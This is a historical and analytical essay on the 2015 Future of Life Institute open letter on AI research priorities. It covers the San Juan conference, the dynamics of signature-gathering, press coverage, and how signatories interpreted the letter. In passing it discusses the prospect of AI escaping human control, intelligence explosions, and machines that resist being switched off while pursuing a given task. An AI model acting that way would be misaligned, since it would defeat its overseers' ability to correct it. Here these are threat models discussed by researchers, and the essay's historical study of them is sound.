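The ban on journalists was meant to encourage candour, but Tegmark also wanted it to protect the agreement he hoped to reach. In the autumn of 2014 he had watched Elon Musk talk about space exploration for an hour at MIT. At the end a student asked about AI, Musk said in his answer that "we are summoning the demon", and most of the coverage was about that phrase. Tegmark concluded that journalists profit from division, while the organisers hoped to build consensus "by highlighting the common ground". He thought that out-of-context quotations were making people with different opinions angry with one another.

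Musk nearly withdrew his support. On 27 December, a week before the meeting, he told Tegmark by phone that he didn't think the plan for a research programme would work. According to Tegmark, Musk feared that it might create a false sense of security and that reckless researchers would press ahead while only claiming to care about safety. Tegmark answered that making the subject mainstream and getting more AI researchers to work on it would bring very large benefits. After the call, Musk agreed to pay for research.

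Musk's objection deserves more attention than it gets in the book. Most critics of FLI thought the worriers were making too much fuss, whereas Musk thought a friendly agreement on research might achieve too little, or even make matters worse. Tegmark's answer doesn't fully address this objection, because safety research and recklessness can increase together, and a company could fund safety research as cover for its recklessness. Tegmark could fairly say that, without the agreement, the reckless researchers would press ahead anyway and there would be less safety research.

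### Three days in San Juan

The Future of Life Institute's programme had five three-hour sessions. Saturday morning was an overview, with one talk on each of the conference's four themes. Ryan Calo spoke on law, Brynjolfsson on economics, Richard Sutton on how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell on the long-term future of AI. Guests then had more than two hours for lunchtime conversation and informal sessions on the beach, as they did again on Sunday.

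According to Slate Star Codex, Sutton, one of the main figures in reinforcement learning, said in his talk that he saw a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of the people in the room. He said that such systems "will not be under our control" and that "inevitably, conventional humans will be less important." He wanted social, legal and political arrangements to make this turn out well. He spoke on the first morning, so the first person to raise loss of control at the conference may well have been a mainstream AI researcher.

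The first full session on a single theme, which began at four o'clock on Saturday, was about economics. The organisers asked how people could get the economic benefits of AI while limiting the harm to workers. Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford gave the talks, and the panel included Brynjolfsson and Robin Hanson. People could have strong opinions on this subject without having any view about superintelligence.

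Sunday morning was about human-level AI. Hassabis, Dileep George of Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon gave short talks, and Rossi and Sutton were among the panellists. The questions in the programme were whether human-level AI would happen, when, and by what route, such as engineering or copying a human brain in software. A note in brackets left several other topics until four o'clock, including what would happen after human-level AI arrived, whether machines would have goals, and ethics. The organisers don't give a reason for the split, but it allowed a researcher to say that human-level AI was possible, or even likely, without also having to defend or attack Bostrom.

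Tegmark reports in his essay for Edge that most of the AI researchers at the conference put the odds of human-level AI in their lifetimes above 50 per cent. He doesn't explain how he knows, and people who accept an invitation to a conference on the future of AI may well expect more of it than their colleagues do. Still, if he is right, many of the guests thought the long-term questions might become practical for people then alive.

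The session on those questions, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", ran from four until seven on Sunday. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and the panel included Legg, Shanahan, Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. The organisers asked what an intelligence explosion would probably lead to, what people could do now to improve the outcome, and whether anyone could contain the resulting system or make it friendly. Bostrom, Tallinn and Yudkowsky appear on the programme only in this session. Tegmark, the moderator, ended the session by handing the microphone to Musk, who announced that he would pay for safety research.

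The Monday morning session was on law and ethics. Joshua Greene of Harvard, Heather Roff and David Vladeck gave talks, and Tom Dietterich, Kent Walker of Google and Calo joined the panel. The questions were about liability, criminal uses of AI, and military and financial systems. The programme includes the same joke about carmakers and lawsuits as the research document, but with 16,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000.

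The organisers discussed superintelligence openly at the conference. Human-level AI and the intelligence explosion had a session each, and two of the four overview talks were also about the long term, which together made up about half of the formal programme. Anyone who attended the whole weekend knew what the organisers were worried about, but someone who read only the letter would have learned much less about it.

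The organisers passed the letter around at the meeting, and Tegmark reports that almost everyone signed. Conn (2015), in *2015*, FLI's review of its first full year, presents this as a large change. She writes that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about AI safety before the conference, and that "essentially everyone" had signed by the end. But a guest could sign without changing any opinion. Selman, for example, had supported research on controlling complex systems since 2009, and in January 2015 he still did not consider superintelligence a great worry. The near-unanimous signing is good evidence that the organisers had found wording everyone could accept, but much weaker evidence that the three-day conference in San Juan had changed anyone's mind.

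### How a list of names can grow

It is reasonable to infer that the organisers chose mild wording in order to collect signatures, though none of them said so. A threshold model, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, shows how this could have worked. In such a model, each person joins in only after a certain number of others, called the person's threshold, have done so.

In a hypothetical example, ten researchers privately think a letter is sensible but don't want to look foolish. One will sign after seeing one signature, another after seeing two, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs ten. The list starts empty, so nobody signs.

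Now suppose the organisers soften the letter a little, so that each researcher needs one fewer signature before signing. The thresholds now run from 0 to 9. The researcher with a threshold of 0 signs the empty list. The next needed one name, so she signs too. That gives the third the two names he needed, and so on until all ten have signed.

In symbols, let *F*(*n*) be the number of researchers whose threshold is *n* or less. When *n* people have signed, *F*(*n*) are willing to be on the list, so signing stops when *F*(*n*) = *n*. With thresholds from 1 to 10, *F*(0) = 0 and signing never starts. With thresholds from 0 to 9, *F*(*n*) = *n* + 1 for every *n* below 10, so signing continues until all ten have signed.

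A prominent first signer can have the same effect as softer wording. If the thresholds are again 1 to 10 and one outsider signs regardless of what anyone else does, the researcher with a threshold of 1 signs next, and the other nine follow one by one. If the outsider is so eminent that the researchers count that signature as five, half of them sign at once.

The process is also fragile. With thresholds of 0 to 9, suppose one phrase bothers the researcher who needed three names, so that he now needs four. Only three people sign, and the letter loses seven of its ten names. An organiser who understood this would remove any word from the draft that might put somebody off. Tegmark notes that the scariest word in the letter was "pitfalls", and he is sure that nobody could have persuaded the Puerto Rico meeting to accept the explicit statements about superintelligence and existential risk that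 FLI obtained in 2017. He wrote that in hindsight, so it doesn't prove that the drafters reasoned this way in 2014.

Some of what the organisers did fits the model well. They recruited a critical mass of guests, put leading AI researchers on the committee and collected the guests' signatures before publishing the letter, so its first public readers saw dozens of names. To keep the list credible, volunteers checked new signatures by hand and removed jokes such as "Skynet" and "HAL 9000".

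Some evidence also suggests that researchers had been keeping their concerns to themselves. Slate Star Codex quotes Russell as finding that senior people who had never expressed concern publicly were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Tegmark writes that many researchers at the meeting began to feel comfortable with the topic once they saw that they had a growing number of peers. However, both men were organisers and wanted this to be true.

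One can't tell from the number of signatures whether people were waiting for others to sign first. If all ten researchers in the example had thresholds of zero, because they agreed with the letter and feared nothing, all ten would still sign. To tell the two cases apart, one would need to know the order in which people signed and whether the later signers had been waiting for the earlier ones. Many people quite likely had thresholds of zero, since the letter was mild and contained little to be embarrassed about.

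### Scott Alexander's argument that the agreement was real

If sceptics and worriers already wanted the same research, the organisers only had to point out that agreement. In his May 2015 post, Alexander argued that they did. He was responding to articles claiming that real AI researchers, unlike Musk and Hawking, were not worried. He first profiled ten living researchers who had expressed concern, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good. But he feared that his list would make the field look split into two hostile camps, and he argued that it wasn't.

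As Alexander read them, the sceptics kept saying that AI was nowhere near human level, with no obvious path to it, and that anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot. He agreed with both points and said that the leading worriers did too. He also didn't think the two sides differed much about dates. He cited a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which AI researchers gave, on average, a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI expected it significantly later. Alexander admitted that people who took the idea seriously might have been more likely to answer the survey.

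He then joked that the sceptics and the worriers held the same position but stated it in a different order. Both thought that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, and that it was probably worth having "a couple of bright people" begin preliminary work on the problem.

Alexander's best evidence came from two people whom journalists regularly quoted as sceptics. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant. Yet he said that "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines", just as people had set up bioethics panels before genetic engineering was widely used. Horvitz doubted that the software of the day could ever lead to something that took over the world, but he said the stakes were high enough to justify some work even if the chance was small. Selman had given Popular Science much the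 same answer in January, four months before Alexander's post. He thought defining the problem of runaway AI was a job for "a few people", and compared it to physicists calculating the effects of a cosmic cataclysm.

That evidence is good support for the organisers, but it comes from only a few sceptics. Alexander names Andrew Ng as one of the researchers such articles often quoted, but he offers no statement from Ng in favour of early research. He also thanks people from MIRI and FLI for helping with the post, so it was not a wholly independent check on FLI's view of the field.

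The agreement was also modest. "A couple of bright people" is about the smallest possible research programme, and it would cost almost nothing. Sceptics and worriers who agree on that may still disagree completely about a programme of two hundred researchers. One of the first readers to comment on the post objected that he would like to see more than a few people working on the problem.

Near the end of his post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander acknowledged "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act". The main disagreement was over whether people could safely wait to deal with the problem until it arose. If AI improves gradually, researchers will be able to study dangerous behaviour in fairly weak systems and correct it. If there is a "hard takeoff", in which ability rises too fast for anyone to react, they will need to have finished much of the work beforehand. Alexander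 added that he saw less evidence than he would have liked that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject understood this second possibility.

This qualification weakens much of what came before it. People who expect a gradual rise and people who fear a hard takeoff can sign the same letter in 2015 because both want a few people to look into the matter. They will probably quarrel later, because the first group will be content with slow progress, while the second sees those few people as a start and will be alarmed if there are still only a few in ten years' time.

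Two days after readers began commenting on the post, Krakovna (2015) recommended it on FLI's website in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. She summed it up as showing that researchers agree "that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". She quoted the hopeful passage, about the sceptics and the believers wanting the same thing, but not the one about how quickly to act.

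### The objection that breadth hid disagreement

A critic could say that the organisers reached consensus by leaving out everything people disagreed about. Selman was not very worried about superintelligence. When Musk publicly announced his donation, he said, "You can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur." Both men signed the letter, and a reader could not tell from its text how much their views differed.

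The organisers reply that they published the long-term concerns openly. They attached the research document, with its passages on control and the intelligence explosion, to the letter. Even Popular Science, in an article that accused other journalists of lying about the letter, reported that the document had a section on fears of superintelligence. The organisers also stated their own opinions publicly. In his essay for Edge, Tegmark compared humanity's possible position to that of an anthill on the site of a future dam, and predicted that thinking machines would be "the most important event in human history", for better or worse. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote on FLI's website, three weeks after the letter came out, that human-level AI was potentially the riskiest invention in history.

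This is a good answer to the charge that the organisers concealed their beliefs, since people who run a deception don't usually publish the evidence under their own names. It is a less complete answer to the complaint about disagreement, because a list of topics doesn't show how many signatories care about each one.

Even a careful reader could easily misunderstand FLI's position, as Sofge, the journalist at Popular Science, did. He read both texts, interviewed Krakovna and Selman, and concluded that FLI wanted people to explore the question of superintelligence without any particular urgency. After Musk announced his funding, Sofge wrote in an update to his article that he had underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action on superintelligence, or perhaps had underestimated how panicked Musk was. Nobody had lied to him, but he had spoken to a sceptical organiser and a founder who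 was trying to calm the press, and had reasonably assumed that they spoke for the whole enterprise.

The worriers also described the letter in stronger terms than its text did. On the day it was released, Musk tweeted that the world's top AI developers had signed a letter "calling for AI-safety research", although the word "safety" doesn't appear in it. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark argues that the signatures made it harder to dismiss people concerned about AI safety as ignorant, because doing so now implied that "a who's who of leading AI researchers" was ignorant too. That follows if "concerned about AI safety" means wanting AI systems to be reliable, which every signatory had endorsed. But if it means fearing the loss of control over superintelligent machines, Tegmark is using the authority of people like Selman and Etzioni to support a view they had rejected.

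## Signatories who said they had endorsed ordinary research

In the weeks after the letter's release, several signatories besides Selman and Etzioni told journalists that superintelligence was remote, or a distraction from more practical problems. Many were reacting to press coverage that had presented the letter as a warning about runaway machines almost as soon as it was out.

### The headlines and Sofge's rebuttal

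*Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) appeared on CNET on 12 January, the day after the letter's release. It opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which Statt placed decades away. He described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that the field would not "grow beyond humanity's control", although the signatories had recommended research and made no pledge.

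The BBC News headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was less accurate, since no signatory had proposed restraining research. The article itself was better. It said the long-term aim was to limit the damage if an AI system in charge of infrastructure broke down, which is a normal engineering goal. But the BBC surrounded this summary with Stephen Hawking's warnings from the previous month, including his remark that AI could "spell the end of the human race".

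By 15 January Erik Sofge had published his rebuttal in Popular Science. He called the BBC's headline a "falsehood" and the letter "a pretty bloodless affair". He pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who worked on the letter or the research document. He thought reporters kept returning to Musk and Hawking, neither of them an AI researcher, because a frightening quotation attracts readers and takes no time to collect. He accused many journalists of lying. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, posted on Slashdot under the name malachiorion (2015), he wrote that tech reporters were getting the story wrong "on purpose".

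Sofge was right about the headlines but had no evidence that anyone had lied. A reporter in a hurry could have made the same mistakes honestly, because FLI existed to reduce risks to human survival, and Hawking and Musk had both signed the letter. Sofge also wrote that AI researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority", but gave no figures. FLI's response to the coverage was mixed. Krakovna was alarmed by it, but Galef's announcement of the letter on FLI's website lists the BBC and CNET articles as sample coverage, alongside Popular Science.

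### Statements about the letter itself

Few signatories publicly explained what they thought they had signed. Selman gave the fullest explanation, complaining to Popular Science that the press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence", which was "not that big of a worry for us". He was concerned about problems such as a mortgage company's software digging so deeply into an applicant's data that it breaks privacy law. He said people often give such systems fairly high-level goals, and that it was reasonable to research how to keep the systems from reaching those goals in ways nobody had anticipated.

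The mortgage software has the same fault as the robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again. Selman therefore accepted much of the research document's technical argument, but he disagreed with the worriers about how far to extend it. His "us" can't have included everyone on the organising committee, because Russell was a member and had written about "species-ending problems".

Itamar Arel is a more typical case, because he had not been at the conference. He founded Binatix, a company that used deep learning to trade stocks, and he signed soon after reading the letter. On 16 January, WIRED's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015) quoted him as saying that it was time to put more resources into understanding what happens when AI takes over blue-collar jobs. He called this change a certainty and doubted that society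 would catch up in time. His comments are the closest thing to an ordinary signatory's reason for signing, although he didn't quite present them as his reason. The letter doesn't mention jobs, so Arel must have found the subject in the research document or already had it in mind.

The same article reported that Murray Shanahan, another member of the organising committee, held a similar view. He thought people needed to deal with the more prosaic worries within the next few years, despite the headlines about a destructive super-mind. Shanahan was talking about priorities and had not dismissed the long-term questions, having sat on the intelligence explosion panel in San Juan two weeks earlier. McMillan (2015), in *AI Won't End the World, But It Might Take Your Job*, published by WIRED on 2 February, reported that the participants he had interviewed agreed that there were short-term and long-term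 issues to worry about, and that the long-term ones were getting all the press.

WIRED's January article compared the San Juan conference with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety standards that restricted their laboratory work. The 2015 signatories accepted no restrictions on their own work, which is a good reason to call the letter a research agenda.

In an essay for Live Science on 28 January, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote that many of his colleagues who had signed the letter wanted to support "the importance of avoiding potential pitfalls of the technology" (Littman, 2015). He thought that signing had hurt them, because the press was treating the phrase "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" as an admission that researchers might be building something uncontrollable. He felt the phrase also implied that AI researchers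 had been "asleep at the wheel", which he said was untrue.

Littman objected to FLI more than to the letter. He believed the institute's main purpose was to shift the AI research agenda dramatically toward "safety" because of a scenario he considered pure science fiction. Yet he ended by welcoming open discussion of how to make AI "robust and beneficial", a phrase from the letter. His use of the phrase despite his hostility to FLI supports the view that the letter's wording committed signatories to little.

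Toby Walsh's account counts against the view that the letter had nothing to do with superintelligence. In January 2015 he introduced it to readers of The Conversation by quoting Hawking and Musk on the threat to humanity, and then wrote that researchers had signed "in response to such concerns". In 2017, after Musk had warned American governors about AI, Walsh called the remarks alarmist in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Most of the 300 researchers he had surveyed expected machines as smart as people to be at least fifty years away. He wasn't too worried about what would come afterwards either, because "a healthy research community" was working on the danger and he expected it to have found the safeguards by then. He was calm partly because other people were doing the long-term research that the document recommends.

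### Statements about AI risk

The best-known sceptical remarks by signatories are about AI in general, and the speakers don't mention the letter. The remarks are good evidence of what the speakers believed in 2015, but weaker evidence of what they thought they had endorsed.

Three signatories appear in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, from the magazine's March 2015 issue. Dileep George of Vicarious said that the field was "a long way away" from building anything that need worry the public. Yann LeCun's view, in the magazine's paraphrase, was that human-level AI was a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal, which made superintelligence moot for the foreseeable future. (He had also said that people should think about precautions anyway.)

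The third was Yoshua Bengio, who later became one of the most prominent researchers worried about AI's dangers. In early 2015 he told the magazine that people in his field were worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He thought it might put off investors and students, and he feared that "crazy people" who believed the claims of extreme danger might attack AI researchers. Both fears gave researchers a reason to play down the claims in public, whether or not those claims were true.

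In a video about a prize he had received from AAAI, Eric Horvitz mentioned the concern that people might lose control of certain kinds of intelligences and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." ITPro and other news outlets soon reported his remarks, ITPro under the headline *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*. On 28 January, BBC News (2015) contrasted him with Hawking and reported that he acknowledged only one concern, privacy, because AI systems would be able to infer more and more about people from their data.

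Both reports also included Horvitz's next sentence, in which he predicted that "we will be very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems." He expected people to take care and expected that care to work, which is a good reason to sign a letter asking for research on keeping AI systems under control. He was still optimistic in November 2017, when he told The Spinoff that humanity was far more likely to be wiped out by humanity than by AI.

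Oren Etzioni had stated his position a month before the letter came out. His main argument, extracted in UW CSE's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), was that the dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared AI starting to act for its own purposes to a calculator starting to make its own calculations. He added that the programs of the day couldn't pass a fourth-grade science test.

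This is a good reply to films about machines that wake up and rebel, but a poor one to the research document, whose drafters don't assume that a machine has purposes of its own. In their account, a machine that resists being switched off is only pursuing the task somebody gave it. Etzioni could answer that nobody needs to build machines that pursue tasks so single-mindedly. The drafters would agree, since they recommend research on how to build machines that don't.

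Etzioni was milder about the long-term question when someone other than Musk raised it. In *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*, an Inverse article by Carmichael written after Musk had helped to start OpenAI at the end of 2015, Etzioni called Musk "irresponsible, disingenuous". But he also said that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over fifty or a hundred years, and that he admired Bostrom's work while disagreeing with many of its conclusions. He thought the real issues were jobs and privacy. To show how far off the danger was, he had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass part of an eighth-grade science test, and all of the more than 8,000 entrants failed. The contest measured the programs of its day and could not show how quickly later ones would improve. Etzioni also surveyed AI experts about superintelligence in 2016.

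Etzioni's remarks explain how he could have signed without contradicting himself. They don't tell us why he did.

Mustafa Suleyman, who had sat on the organising committee, was the bluntest of the signatories. *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* (Mizroch, 2015), published in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported his remarks at a machine learning event in London in June 2015. Speaking for DeepMind, Suleyman said that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". He described AI as a tool that people would control and limit, as they do washing machines and tractors.

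The newspaper then misrepresented Suleyman roughly as CNET had misrepresented the letter, but in the opposite direction. In its opening sentence, it said Google's researchers call anyone who talks about AI destroying humanity "preposterous". In the quotation further down, Suleyman calls it preposterous to spend time now on "consciousness and robot rights". He took safety seriously enough that DeepMind had made an ethics and safety board a condition of its sale to Google, although he wouldn't tell Mizroch who was on it.

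Suleyman spoke of "our perspective", but views at DeepMind differed somewhat. His co-founder Shane Legg, for one, took the long-term danger seriously. *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015) was more balanced than Suleyman's speech. In it, the three founders wrote that they had argued for years that everyone should think seriously about AI safety. They denied that human-level AI was just around the corner and expected the remaining problems to take "a generation of talented researchers". They wrote that this would give the field time to deal with the "subtle safety and ethical questions" that would arise.

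Suleyman held his view for a long time. In September 2023 Fortune (2023) quoted his remark to *MIT Technology Review* that existential-risk talk had been "a completely bonkers distraction" from matters such as privacy, bias and facial recognition. He sounded different by December 2025, when he was running Microsoft's AI division, which had just announced a superintelligence team. He told Bloomberg (2025) that superintelligence, by which he meant a system better than all humans combined at every task, came with "a great deal of risk", and that it was very uncertain how to contain it. None of these remarks is about the letter, and the 2025 remark can't show what he thought he was signing ten years earlier.

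### Why they doubted an intelligence explosion

Some of the sceptics felt that the danger was far away, but they also had a technical argument. Selman explained it to Popular Science by distinguishing what a computer can do in principle from what it can do with a realistic amount of resources. He thought people who had worked in AI for twenty or thirty years understood this better than newcomers.

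The argument depends on how fast the work grows as a hard problem gets larger. Suppose a machine has to find the best combination of *n* yes-or-no choices and has no better method than trying them all. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. If the machine can handle 50 choices in a day, making it 1,000 times faster raises that to only about 60, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, a machine that becomes *k* times faster can handle log₂ *k* more choices in the same time.

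If the machine improves itself repeatedly, becoming 1,000 times faster in each round, its speed grows exponentially, but the size of the problem it can solve grows only linearly, from 50 to 60 to 70 to 80. If intelligence is mostly a matter of solving problems like this one, an intelligence explosion would produce surprisingly little extra intelligence.

Littman made a similar case in his essay. He wrote that most of the computational problems people associate with human intelligence are "NP-complete", a class of problems with no known fast general method. His example, breaking codes by factoring large numbers, was a poor one, since nobody has shown that factoring belongs to this class and most experts doubt it. He argued that people don't actually solve such problems. "By and large, we cheat," he wrote, explaining that people build a simplified model of the world and solve that.

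His answer weakens his argument. If people get by with simplified models, machines can too, and theirs might be much better. The limits on exact calculation also apply to people, and the mathematics doesn't put the ceiling for machines just above human ability. The argument is quite strong against the idea that a machine able to redesign itself would grow more intelligent without limit. It is much weaker against the idea that machines could become considerably more capable than people, which would be enough to raise the worries about control.

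In January 2015 Selman also said that mainstream AI researchers expected human-level performance in some abilities, such as speech and vision, within ten or twenty years. He thought it "much less clear" whether computers would ever be great programmers or great mathematicians, and suspected that the barriers might be fundamental. His forecast was an expert's guess about a fast-changing field and did not follow from the mathematics of hard problems.

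### Two versions of one article

Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, and Horvitz set out the most considered sceptical position. They are the second and third names on FLI's list of signatories. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) appeared on the Computing Community Consortium's blog on 26 January 2015, two weeks after the letter, in response to "several luminaries speaking publicly about the threat of AI". They wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". They named three important risks: programming errors, cyberattacks and what they called the Sorcerer's Apprentice, a machine that obeys an instruction too literally. For example, a driverless car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 300 miles an hour and run over pedestrians.

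That sentence caused a small argument on the forum LessWrong, where many people worried about superintelligence. A poster complained that the two men were playing down existential risk, and ended the quotation at "science fact". Another reader objected that the quotation left out the rest of the paragraph, which said that a great deal of work remained. The poster added the missing text and changed the post's title to *(misleading title removed)*. A third person read the article as telling the public not to panic about the Terminator, because researchers knew that safety was important and were working on it.

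The poster's main objection still held after the correction. Dietterich and Horvitz had treated an out-of-control superintelligence as just another badly instructed machine, and hadn't asked whether its superior intelligence would make the mistake harder to correct. They wanted machines that work out what people intend and notice their own misunderstandings. The poster thought this sensible but "hopelessly beyond the current state of the art", which was a fair assessment in early 2015.

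In October 2015 the two men published a longer version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, in *Communications of the ACM*. The car in their example now drove at 125 miles an hour. They added two risks to the original three: confused handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They replaced the sentence about science fiction with Selman and Littman's argument that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of computational complexity. But they conceded that self-design might lead to "significant jumps in competencies".

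They also supported long-term research more clearly. They wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating how people might lose control of machine intelligence, however slight and distant they thought the danger, and called for deeper study of whether superintelligence could lead to "even temporary losses of control". But they described the near-term problems as more important.

The October article reads like the letter and the research document rewritten by sceptics. It covers the same mixture of software faults, security, economics and loss of control, but clearly ranks them by importance, which FLI's drafters had avoided doing. It is imperfect evidence of what Dietterich and Horvitz thought in January, because they may have changed their minds over nine months of argument. In between, Dietterich certainly emphasised the near term. He said in a March news release from Oregon State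 University, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), that the biggest risk was that algorithms "may not always work". He wanted systems that stay safe when their AI components make mistakes. He also welcomed Musk's $10 million and said that the risks of AI were getting "some long-overdue attention".

### How well this reading fits the texts

The sceptics described the letter accurately. They said they had supported useful research and had not warned anybody about superintelligence, and nothing in the letter's four paragraphs contradicts them. But "ordinary" is slightly too weak a word for the research, which the drafters called a significant expansion of the field. Selman's claim that the letter was meant to raise near-term concerns also goes beyond the text, which does not mention mortgages, truck drivers or superintelligence.

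The account fits the research document less well. Sofge mentioned that FLI had "included a section" about fears of superintelligence, suggesting a small concession to a minority, but the long-term part takes up nearly half of the main text. FLI's interest in the subject was also public. On 14 January the University of Washington announced that two of its professors had signed and told readers that FLI was "currently focusing on potential risks from the development of human-level artificial intelligence".

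A sceptic can reply that the document only proposes questions to study, and that researchers can study a question without fearing the answer. Sofge made this distinction when he wrote that FLI had raised "not the threat, but the question" of runaway AI. According to Sofge, Selman's position was that there is nothing to safeguard against until somebody has shown that the catastrophe is possible in principle. In October, Dietterich and Horvitz likewise proposed that researchers first study the loss of control, then develop safety practices if they found a significant risk.

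"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" recommended research on how to contain AI systems that misbehave and how to build machines that don't resist being switched off. It recommended starting this work without waiting for proof that anyone would need it, and compared it to home insurance, which people buy without knowing whether there will be a fire.

The better order depends largely on how much time there is. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes five years to find out whether the danger is real and twenty more to develop the safeguards. If dangerous machines are at least 25 years away, it is more efficient to study the danger first, because that avoids work on safeguards that may turn out to be useless. Etzioni's scale of fifty to a hundred years left more than enough time for this. If Legg was right to forecast human-level AI in the mid-2020s, the safeguards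 might arrive fifteen years late. Both men could sign the letter because it says only that research can begin today, not which research should come first.

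## Signatories who said they had endorsed concern about advanced AI

Elon Musk read the letter very differently from Selman and Etzioni. On 15 January, four days after its release, FLI announced that he would fund a research programme, and he cited the signatures as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them. The robotics website Robohub carried the announcement in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015).

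Whether Musk was right depends on what "AI safety" means. In the same announcement, FLI followed the letter closely, describing a call for AI systems that are robust and beneficial, "doing what we want them to do". Every signatory had said that safety in this sense was important. Weld and Etzioni had used the word "safe" about ordinary software agents in 1994. But Musk also talked about scenarios in which human civilization never recovers, and anyone who heard him cite "leading AI researchers" could easily suppose that those researchers had the same scenarios in mind.

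Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, and he had promised the money in San Juan a week before the letter became public, but he made it sound as if he were following the experts.

### Soares on the birth of a field

Nate Soares signed the letter as a researcher at MIRI and was its executive director by the summer. In *An Astounding Year*, a July 2015 post on MIRI's blog, he recalled arriving in Puerto Rico expecting people to object to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead he found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead", and a shared wish to work on them.

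Soares thought January 2015 was the turning point for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that people want. By his count, fewer than five people had been working on it full-time a year before he wrote. He expected some people would eventually see the conference as "the birthplace of the field of AI alignment".

Soares's surprise is some evidence that the other guests changed their minds in San Juan, because he had come prepared for an argument. But he may have misjudged their views beforehand. The consensus he describes also committed them to little. Selman could have agreed that "many challenges lie ahead" without changing his view of superintelligence. Soares also writes that the consensus "resulted in" the letter and the research document, but the organisers had drafted the document before the guests arrived.

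Soares had a reason to be enthusiastic. MIRI's summer fundraiser opened the next day, FLI had awarded the institute $300,000 in grants, and he thanked long-standing donors in the post for bringing the work to a "tipping point". It is harder to attribute to fundraising the post's news that Stuart Russell and Bart Selman had both just become research advisers to MIRI. Six months earlier Selman had played down superintelligence to Popular Science, and now he was advising the organisation most closely identified with that worry. He had not necessarily changed his mind, since he had always thought that a few people should try to define the problem of runaway AI, and MIRI had a research team of three working on that.

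At the end of 2015, the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Wars* claimed that few AI researchers had been worried about AI safety at the start of the year, "but that all changed quickly". As evidence, it listed the conference, two open letters, large grants, and many articles quoting Musk, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak, none of whom was an AI researcher. This is good evidence that money and publicity increased, but we can't infer much from it about how many researchers became worried.

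### What Tilli and Sandberg thought the letter said

Cecilia Tilli, another signatory, listed the letter's claims in a March Slate article, *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence* (Tilli, 2015). She counted three, all stronger than the letter's own wording.

She wrote that current research aims mainly at systems that act "at (or above) human level". The letter describes systems that perceive and act in an environment, and doesn't compare them with people. She also wrote that AI is advancing "very quickly", where the letter has "steadily", and that AI could help humanity greatly but could also be "extremely damaging". The letter mentions only "potential pitfalls".

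Tilli probably took some of this from the research document, whose long-term section opens with the hope of developing AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute attributes that hope to "some AI researchers" and calls it a long-term goal, while Tilli made it the main aim of current work. She went on to list the alarmed headlines as a reaction to the letter, so she wasn't simply repeating the newspapers. She had signed the letter, but when she wrote about it two months later, she remembered a bolder text.

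Anders Sandberg, who worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and had been a guest in San Juan, was more careful. In *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary for the Oxford Martin School dated 22 January, Sandberg (2015) first raised the obvious objection that nobody wants harmful AI, so there is no need to ask for beneficial AI. He answered that researchers usually call a system useful if it performs a task well, which doesn't mean it has a good effect on the world. A better translation program makes translation cheaper, but it also puts translators out of work and spreads errors that readers may not notice. He also discussed high-frequency trading, surveillance, and learning algorithms that absorb discriminatory assumptions nobody can see.

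Dietterich or Horvitz would have agreed with all of that. But Sandberg then wrote that "the most serious risks" come from very smart systems that may emerge further in the future. Such systems would make it easier to achieve goals, whether they amplified a person's abilities or acted on their own, but those goals would not have to be sane or moral. He thought making the systems safe was a hard problem that people should start on early. He also worried that if unemployment reached 50 per cent, or systems began to improve themselves, there would be no time to develop sensible policies from scratch.

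Sandberg was clearly one of the worried signatories, but he didn't claim that the others shared his worry. He said one of the main reasons for the letter was that so little effort had gone into controlling complex, adaptive and possibly self-improving technology. He added that the letter made sense even for people who didn't fear superintelligence or existential risk. This describes the letter well because it separates what he feared from what the text asked people to accept.

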